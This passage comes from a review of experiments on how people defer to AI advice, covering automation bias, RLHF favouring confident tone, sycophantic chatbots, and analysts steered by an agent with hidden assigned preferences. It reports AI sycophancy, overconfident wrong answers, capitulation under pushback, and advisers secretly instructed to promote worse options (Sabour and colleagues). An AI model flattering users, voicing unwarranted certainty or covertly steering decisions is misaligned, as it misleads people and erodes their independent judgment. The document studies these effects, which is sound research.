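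Payment helped only partly. Paid participants asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3), and their accuracy improved in all three studies. Even so, paid participants with the AI were correct only a little more than half as often as those without it. Under the payment rule in Study 2, the average participant would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 7 cents without it, while anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

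Payment made people more willing to decline in Study 3, where the researchers reminded them of the stakes at every question, but most of the difference between those with and without the AI remained. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

They argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, because they had no record of the model's accuracy and never saw its name. Someone who had found chatbots good at trivia had a reason to accept its answers. The effect of payment is better evidence that people trusted the AI too readily. If participants consulted it less when mistakes cost money, some of them probably had doubts that they ignored when mistakes were free.

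The experiments also don't establish that the AI's fluency caused the effect. All the participants who saw advice got it from an AI that sounded sure, so a wrong answer from a friend, or a hedged one from the AI, might have influenced them about as much. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt they had less to lose by committing when an answer was available, or mistook the AI's fluency for a sign that they themselves knew enough.

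It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the AI being wrong. With a reliable model, saying "I don't know" less often would usually be an improvement. In July 2026, the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on all but the hardest one.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call these System 1 and System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a System 3, which can assist or replace the other two.

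In three experiments, 1,372 people solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult an AI assistant (ChatGPT running GPT-4o, according to The Algorithmic Bridge), and the researchers controlled whether it gave the right answer.

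*The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article, summarises the results. People used the AI on more than half of the problems. Their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, and they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. If those effects held, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time.

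These experiments are in one way better evidence of automation bias than the film questions. A person who hasn't seen a film can't work out what colour the turtle is, but a puzzle about a bat and a ball contains everything needed to check the AI's answer. However, the puzzles are meant to mislead people, so some participants who gave the AI's wrong answer may have worked through the problem and made the same mistake themselves.

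Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered more if they trusted AI more, liked effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but wrong AI answers still reduced their accuracy. This is broadly consistent with the film studies, where payment reduced the harm from wrong advice but left much of it in place. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would rather have given no answer.

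### How training can favour an assured tone

Developers can make a chatbot sound surer without intending to. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to reject hedged responses, the chatbot will learn to hedge less, even on questions it is likely to get wrong.

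Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in models from 2023. GPT and LLaMA-2 models that had gone through this training expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions did the opposite. The researchers also used a publicly available reward model to score different ways of beginning an answer. Plain statements such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

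The human ratings behind that reward model showed a weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters mildly preferred plain statements. But users take plain statements as confident. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of each answer, the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

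Raters may have had good reason to reject hedged responses. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed doubt, so a rater who preferred correct answers would reject more of the hedged ones. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise the hedge itself. This may have happened, because the openings Zhou and colleagues tested contained no answers that could be right or wrong.

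The way developers test models can add to the problem. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluating models for accuracy encourages them to make things up. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model gets a better score by guessing. The unpaid participants in the film studies had no reason to decline to answer either, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

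Training methods have changed since 2023, so Zhou and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how current models sound. The answers that Marcoccia and colleagues collected in July 2026 offer a few more recent examples. One question was what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and the correct answer was a Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a Toyota Auris. None of the three expressed any real doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a database of cars in films. On another question, though, the same Claude model explained that the answer varied between comic albums and offered to look up a particular album.

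These examples show that models from mid-2026 could still sound sure of a wrong answer. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the questions to cause errors. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat Steyvers and colleagues' comparison with current models on questions people ordinarily ask.

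## Experiments on the user's ego: self-confidence, rank and flattery

A machine that sounds sure will not persuade everyone equally, because people differ in how sure they are of themselves. Researchers have good evidence that people who think highly of their own judgment accept less advice, so they may reject good advice that contradicts them. Researchers also have good evidence that people rate a machine more highly when it flatters them, but much less evidence that flattery leads people to approve the machine's mistakes.

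### Why people discount advice

In a 2000 paper on how people use advice, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described egocentric discounting, the tendency to favour one's own opinion over an adviser's. Ego is one possible cause, but they suggested another: people know the reasons for their own opinion and usually see only the adviser's conclusion. If this is the cause, showing people the adviser's reasons should reduce discounting more than it would if the cause were ego.

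Higher rank seems to make people discount advice more. In 2011 Kelly See and colleagues linked power to greater confidence, less use of advice and lower accuracy. In 2012 Leigh Tost and colleagues found that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as well as novices, partly because they felt competitive.

These studies tested advice from people, and the results may not apply to machines. If powerful people reject advice because they feel competitive, a senior doctor might accept a correction from software that she would resent from a colleague. If they reject it because they are confident, she would probably reject the correction from either.

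Confident people are also less likely to ask for advice, according to research cited in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025). Experiments that show everyone the advice do not measure this effect.

### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's estimates and sometimes without. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when the researchers judged both against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

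The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate with its help. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, they gave the AI's information a weight of 0.26, where 1 would be correct, and their own a weight of 0.88.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its help sometimes made the radiologists less accurate, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction improves an estimate. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The Danish physicians who saw AI and dipstick results together made a similar mistake.

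The experiment is weak evidence that ego causes underreliance. The radiologists did not give their own readings too much weight in absolute terms, and the researchers did not measure how much the radiologists cared about being right. Few openly distrusted the AI either, since only 16% described it as inaccurate in a survey at the end.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would gain, although skilled doctors were somewhat protected in the experiments with planted errors.

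### Overconfidence or distrust of the machine

People who give a machine's advice too little weight may be underrating the machine or overrating themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment on fact-checking. In its first stage, 1,501 members of the public each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true.

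For each statement, participants saw an estimate from the language model GPT-4o of how likely it was to be true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer as well as a chance to win $20.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, but they would have done better by following it when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

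The researchers then estimated how strongly participants responded to their own evidence and to the AI's. The table applies the results of a simple version of this analysis, and the radiologists' weights, to an invented case in which the AI gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and the person's own evidence suggests 30%. The example assumes that the two sources are independent and that the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand.

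| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI's evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | 40% |

The final estimate comes from converting each probability to odds, raising the odds to the power of their weight and multiplying the results. With correct weights, odds of 4 to 1 for the claim and 7 to 3 against it combine to 12 to 7 in favour, or 63%. The fact-checkers and the radiologists would both wrongly lean against the claim, the former because they exaggerate their own evidence and the latter because they mostly ignore the AI's.

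According to Agarwal and colleagues' fuller analysis, correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The comparison can't establish this, because the two experiments also differed in task and AI system.

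Overconfidence can have causes other than ego. A person who skims one web page may be too sure of the answer because they don't know what they missed. Participants who said they had not used outside sources were especially overconfident, which fits this explanation. To test the effect of ego, an experiment would have to change how much people cared about being right, or being seen to be right, while keeping their information the same.

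Whatever its cause, underreliance does more harm as machines improve. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated how accurate the same people would be if they worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year. With web access, the model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. When people saw its estimates and made the final decisions, predicted accuracy fell to 83.0%. With GPT-4o, on the same sample of statements, giving people the final decision raised predicted accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the same estimate in the same way whichever model it came from. They might trust a model more if they knew how good it was.

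### People who consider themselves experts

In some jobs, people may accept more of a machine's advice if it gives less. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating an investment. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

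Some participants got advice on every decision. For the others, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would give advice when it judged that doing so would help, but they chose the two decisions without advice at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen.

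| Self-rated financial skill | Switched: AI always advised | Switched: AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The people with the highest opinion of their own skill were far less likely to switch when the AI always advised than when it had sometimes stayed silent. The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant.

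Participants' responses to the AI's silence depended more on how they saw themselves than on their ability. The accuracy of their first choices did not predict how they would respond. Among self-rated experts who had made a poor first choice, those who always got advice and those who sometimes did not accepted it at similar rates before the AI first withheld any. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always got advice and rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, in the other. Silence therefore seems mainly to have kept these people from losing interest in the advice.

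Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. When the AI sometimes stayed silent, self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort in reconciling its advice with their own judgment. But in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounted for only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance among these people, and the rest remains unexplained.

Injured pride is another possible explanation. On the two decisions where the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended a good alternative to everyone in the other group, even those who had already chosen well. Self-rated experts may have resented these needless corrections. People who had experienced more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, which counts against this idea. But with only 115 self-rated experts across both groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

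Greater acceptance tended to help in this experiment because all the advice was sound, but it would do harm if the AI's advice were bad. Before using silence to make experts more receptive, a hospital or bank would need to know that its system is usually right when it gives advice.

### Doubt after rejecting advice

People who reject advice can still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, in which 440 people played a money-sharing game after a short conversation with another player. Each participant predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate said to come from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction.

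Participants became less confident after seeing the estimate, especially those who rejected it. A measure such as the switch rate would count these people as unaffected. Their doubt may have been reasonable, since disagreement from a competent adviser is evidence that one is wrong. People who accepted the advice may have lost less confidence because their new prediction no longer conflicted with it.

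Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among those who judged their own accuracy poorly. Holding firm when confident can therefore be sensible for people who know when they are right, and need not be a sign of ego.

Every group in the experiment received advice. Confidence might have fallen anyway when people had to reconsider their predictions, so the size of the AI's effect is uncertain.

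### Praise from a computer

In 1997 B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University published "Silicon sycophants", an experiment on flattery. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, says participants played a text-based guessing game in which the computer gave feedback after each round. Some got generic feedback. Others got praise, which the researchers described as either based on their performance or unrelated to it.

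People who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better about themselves than people who got generic feedback. They also rated their own performance higher, enjoyed the game more and thought the computer was more competent.

The higher rating for competence matters most for deference, because people rely more on sources they think are competent. A computer that praises users regardless of their performance has shown no skill at judging it. But Fogg and Nass measured opinions of the computer, and a higher opinion doesn't always lead someone to follow its advice.

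### Chatbots that take the user's side

Modern chatbots can flatter people by agreeing with them as well as by praising them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer. The chatbot is likely to say yes, and is also likely to say yes if asked whether they are getting shorter.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed them about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be at fault, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

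The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person whom the forum had blamed, and read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

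| Effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
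| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People were more convinced that they were right after the AI told them so, and they preferred the AI that did this. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as people called the critical AI those things.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy, because neither experiment included a neutral AI. Some of the difference may come from people who lost confidence or took offence when the critical AI condemned them. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so it is unclear how many participants were wrong to feel more justified after the conversation.

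The effect on people's judgments was larger when they imagined being someone else than when they discussed their own behaviour. One might expect the opposite if the main cause were a wish to feel good about oneself. People who read about a stranger's conflict may simply have deferred to the AI's verdict. But they would also have had weaker opinions to begin with, so the comparison doesn't rule ego out.

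In a later version of the research, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. According to The Decoder, the researchers told people in one experiment that the response came from either a human or an AI, and knowing that it came from an AI did not protect them from its influence. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour, and mattered less than what the response endorsed.

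The effects may also reach beyond a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants in total. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots based on four language models. Some chatbots validated the users' opinions and others challenged them.

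After brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

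The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. Flattery may therefore influence beliefs mainly by keeping people talking to a source that selects facts to suit them. A chatbot that stopped complimenting people but still presented only one side could be just as misleading.

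### When users disagree with the model

A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's answer may challenge it to see whether the answer changes. This is a poor test if the chatbot backs down too easily. Alnasser and colleagues found that models often apologise without changing their answers, and also measured how often they back down. They gave each of 14 models 2,310 challenges, which ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false" and contained criticism but no new evidence.

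On average, the models softened their original claim in 18% of replies, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, which had helped write the questions, dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model dropped its claim in 40%. A user who is used to one model could therefore easily misread another.

When users challenged a piece of advice, the models referred them to an outside authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 28% of replies, and in 57% of those about health. They did so in only 6% of replies about facts. A referral can be useful, but it doesn't tell the user whether the original advice was right.

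These figures do not measure sycophancy directly, because a model that drops a wrong claim has improved its answer. A 2024 study by Laban and colleagues, which Alnasser and colleagues cite, found that when users simply asked "are you sure?", models reversed their answers about 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a self-assured reviewer who is mistaken could get a model to give way, then take its agreement as independent confirmation.

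### Does flattery make people approve wrong advice?

None of these flattery experiments tested whether praised reviewers miss more of a machine's errors. But people rate a flattering machine as more competent and say they trust it more, and people who trust a machine more tend to check it less. This implies that a flattered reviewer should miss more errors.

Experiments directly support the first step, but the increases in trust reported in Cheng and colleagues' preprint were under 10%, even compared with an AI that condemned people. The second step is less dependable, because Skitka's team found that faith in computers was only weakly related to commission errors when people had to look for the contrary evidence.

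The imagined conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' research come closest to a direct test, because the AI's favourable verdict contradicted the forum's and people still tended to accept it. But the questionable verdict was itself the flattery, so the experiment can't show whether praise would make someone accept an unrelated error, such as a wrong drug dose.

Flattery could make some people defer less. It can raise their self-confidence as well as their trust in the machine, and Lee and Moray's work suggests that people rely on a machine less when they trust themselves more. A flattered reviewer might therefore be more likely to reject advice that contradicts them and less likely to question advice that agrees with them.

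To test this, researchers could praise a random half of the reviewers for their earlier work, then ask all of them to review a machine's recommendations, some of which are wrong. Each reviewer would record an answer before seeing the machine's. The researchers could then compare how often praised and unpraised reviewers accepted wrong advice, both when it contradicted their first answer and when it agreed with it. When it agreed, the researchers would also need to record whether reviewers looked at other evidence before approving the answer.

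## What people say about the machine's influence and what they do

People's accounts of a machine often don't match what they do with its advice. The Greek teachers rated the AI grader as less able than a colleague, yet corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's. Asking reviewers how much a machine influenced them may therefore be unreliable, though it is easier than planting errors in its advice or praising half of the reviewers at random.

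### An agent that favoured options by coin flip

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little step-by-step instruction. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, they asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a farm advisory service with the help of an agent, Claude Code.

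The service belonged to a fictional cooperative, and about 40% of its members had signed up. The board would expand it only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
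| Method of comparison | Change over time on enrolled farms, compared with change on other farms | Direct comparison of enrolled and other farms, adjusted for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equal | By production |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | Discontinue it |

These choices could decide the outcome. Suppose the service raises productivity by 5% on 80 small farms and by 1% on 20 large ones, and the small farms grow 40% of the crop. The average gain is 4.2% if every farm counts equally, which is above the board's threshold, but 2.6% if farms are weighted by production, which is below it.

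For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's position had been set in advance, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study.

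On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so this is the same rate as if they had blindly adopted its option in 72% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

The agent also changed opinions that analysts had already expressed. When it opposed them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These reversals probably come from a few dozen decisions at most, because in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. Many of those analysts probably had no view yet, so the agent more often gave analysts an opinion than changed one they already held.

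Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the study had only 50 participants, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct effect on the recommendation itself. Its preference shifted the analysts' recommendations by about 17 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate is also less precise because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

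Herdağdelen and colleagues warn against treating the result as reassuring. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts chose what to recommend, their earlier choices had strongly influenced whether the service passed the board's test.

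A manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would therefore miss most of the agent's influence. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered.

### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

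Some commentators concluded that the analysts did not know they were being influenced. 新智元's *现实版"思想钢印"！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese article, quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind comparing the result to classic subconscious manipulation. The evidence that the analysts were unaware is weaker than it sounds, because they could read everything the agent argued and only the coin flip was secret. Also, a request to justify a choice is a request for reasons, and an analyst who learns from a colleague why one method suits the data will normally give that reason in a report without naming the colleague.

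The answers about ownership are also hard to interpret. They concerned the recommendation, the last step, where the agent's direct influence was weakest, so some of the analysts who called the recommendation their own may have been right.

The study shows that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgment. If the coin had landed the other way, many of the same analysts would probably have chosen the other option and given the agent's arguments for it with equal confidence. An employer therefore can't tell from the justification whether the analyst made the decision.

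### Persuasion or deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts deferred to the agent or its arguments persuaded them.

Persuasion is plausible because both options were defensible, so the agent could argue well for either. The researchers write that its influence lay in "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. People who heard only one side might have been persuaded by the argument without deferring to the agent.

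On the other hand, in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. People can't easily weigh an argument without knowing the objections to it, so these cases look more like deference. The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, which would be stronger evidence of deference. The agent's preference raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant.

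Neither option was wrong, so in either case the analysts did not over-rely on the agent in the usual sense. The danger is that many people will make the same choice for the same reason. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts followed these default preferences as often as the assigned ones, and each decision were independent of the others, about 55% of analysts (0.86⁴) would make the same four analytical choices, compared with about 6% if they tossed coins. The real difference would be smaller because analysts share habits even without AI, but a board that hired three firms and got matching reports could easily overestimate how much independent support it had.

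### Fewer serious errors

Using the agent also seemed to improve the analysts' work. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median analyst took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without.

The comparison is not a fair test of the agent's benefits because only 11 people worked without AI, and they chose to, which means they may have differed from the others in skill or care. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Still, the gap is large, and an employer might reasonably accept some loss of independence for far fewer mistakes.

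*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, found a less favourable trade-off. In it, 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used an agent to complete a company's hiring test. People who left more of the work to the agent got further, but their answers were invalid more often. Those with more expertise tended to break the problem into parts and check the agent's output, so they got less done. Everyone in the Anthropic study had passed a test of causal inference, which may partly explain why so few of them made serious errors with the agent.

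Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience in data analysis. The researchers instructed the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less consistently. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, although this is unlikely to account for an effect as large as the one on the analytical decisions.

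### Moral advice from ChatGPT

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied whether people notice an adviser's influence on their moral judgments by asking them about it directly. They first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a judgment on a dilemma of this kind, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The study had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement* by bidt, a Bavarian research institute.

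Krügel and colleagues found that people's judgments tended to follow the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet about 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. Many of them could have been right, since advice often agrees with what a person already thinks. But the judgments people said they would have made without advice also leaned toward the answer they had read. The researchers had assigned the answers at random, so the groups should have held similar views without advice. Some participants must therefore have been mistaken about what they would have thought.

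This is better evidence of unnoticed influence than the analysts' failure to mention their agent. The follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), also helps to distinguish persuasion from deference. People followed the chatbot's advice about as readily when it gave no reasons, so its arguments can't have been the main cause. The pattern was similar when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser. People facing an unpleasant dilemma may welcome a definite answer from any source. Analysts choosing a statistical method have less need for one, so the agent's arguments may have mattered more to them. Researchers could measure how much the arguments mattered by giving some analysts the agent's preference without its reasons.

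### The bias blind spot

In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Any one of them could have been right, but most people can't be less biased than the typical person.

Pronin's later work suggests that this is because people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. Many influences leave no sign that a person could find. A radiologist who remembers studying a scan closely has a sincere reason to think the machine's rating didn't sway her. Her memory is accurate, but she can't know from it what she would have concluded without seeing the rating.

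Professionals may have more reason to overlook an influence, because their reputation depends on their judgment. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house after giving them different list prices for it. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the list price influenced them as much as the students. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the house's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

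Sellers usually set a list price with some knowledge of the market, so the agents may have been right to take account of it. But their explanations left it out, even though it had affected their valuations. Some agents may have known this and been unwilling to admit it, since clients pay them for an independent opinion. Data analysts have a similar incentive to leave an AI agent out of their explanations, so it is hard to tell whether they are unaware of its influence or want to look competent.

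### Calling a bad adviser helpful

People's opinions of an adviser can be as unreliable as their accounts of its influence. In September 2026 Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design, in which each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and some of those also used established influence tactics.

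The advisers with hidden objectives raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of participants still called the adviser with only a hidden objective helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral one. The difference was larger in the financial decisions (86.8% compared with 97.5%), so the ratings did contain some information. But a company would learn little from such ratings about whether its adviser was harming people.

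Unlike the analysts' options, some of these options were designed to be better than others, so the shift was harmful. People could still have found the conversation helpful in other ways, for example because it clarified what they wanted. Their answers don't prove they thought the advice was good, although users seldom have a better adviser to compare it with.

### Preferring a human and following a machine

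People also say they would rather take advice from a person. In November 2026, Andreas Kappes and colleagues reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much as human advice did.

An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar experiments. Participants said which adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for real money over 26 or 32 rounds, with either human or AI advice. A stated preference may influence which adviser people choose but have little effect once they have the advice. If so, a preference for human advisers would protect people from a machine's mistakes only as long as they could avoid asking it, which an investor whose bank offers only a chatbot can't do.

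In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found that AI could influence investors more than human advisers did. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Advice from people paid to promote a fund had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

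The two results are compatible if chatbots argue better than most paid advisers. Greubel and colleagues let each adviser make its own case, so their comparison reflects any difference in skill as well as people's attitudes to machines. It is also hard to attribute the choice of the worse fund to a sound argument, because there was no good case for it.

People can overstate a machine's influence on them as well as understate it. Students in Dzindolet's target-spotting experiments said they favoured automated aids but neglected them more than human ones.

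### What surveys of trust can reveal

In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems. Yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The two figures cover different groups, but they suggest that many people rely on systems they don't fully trust.

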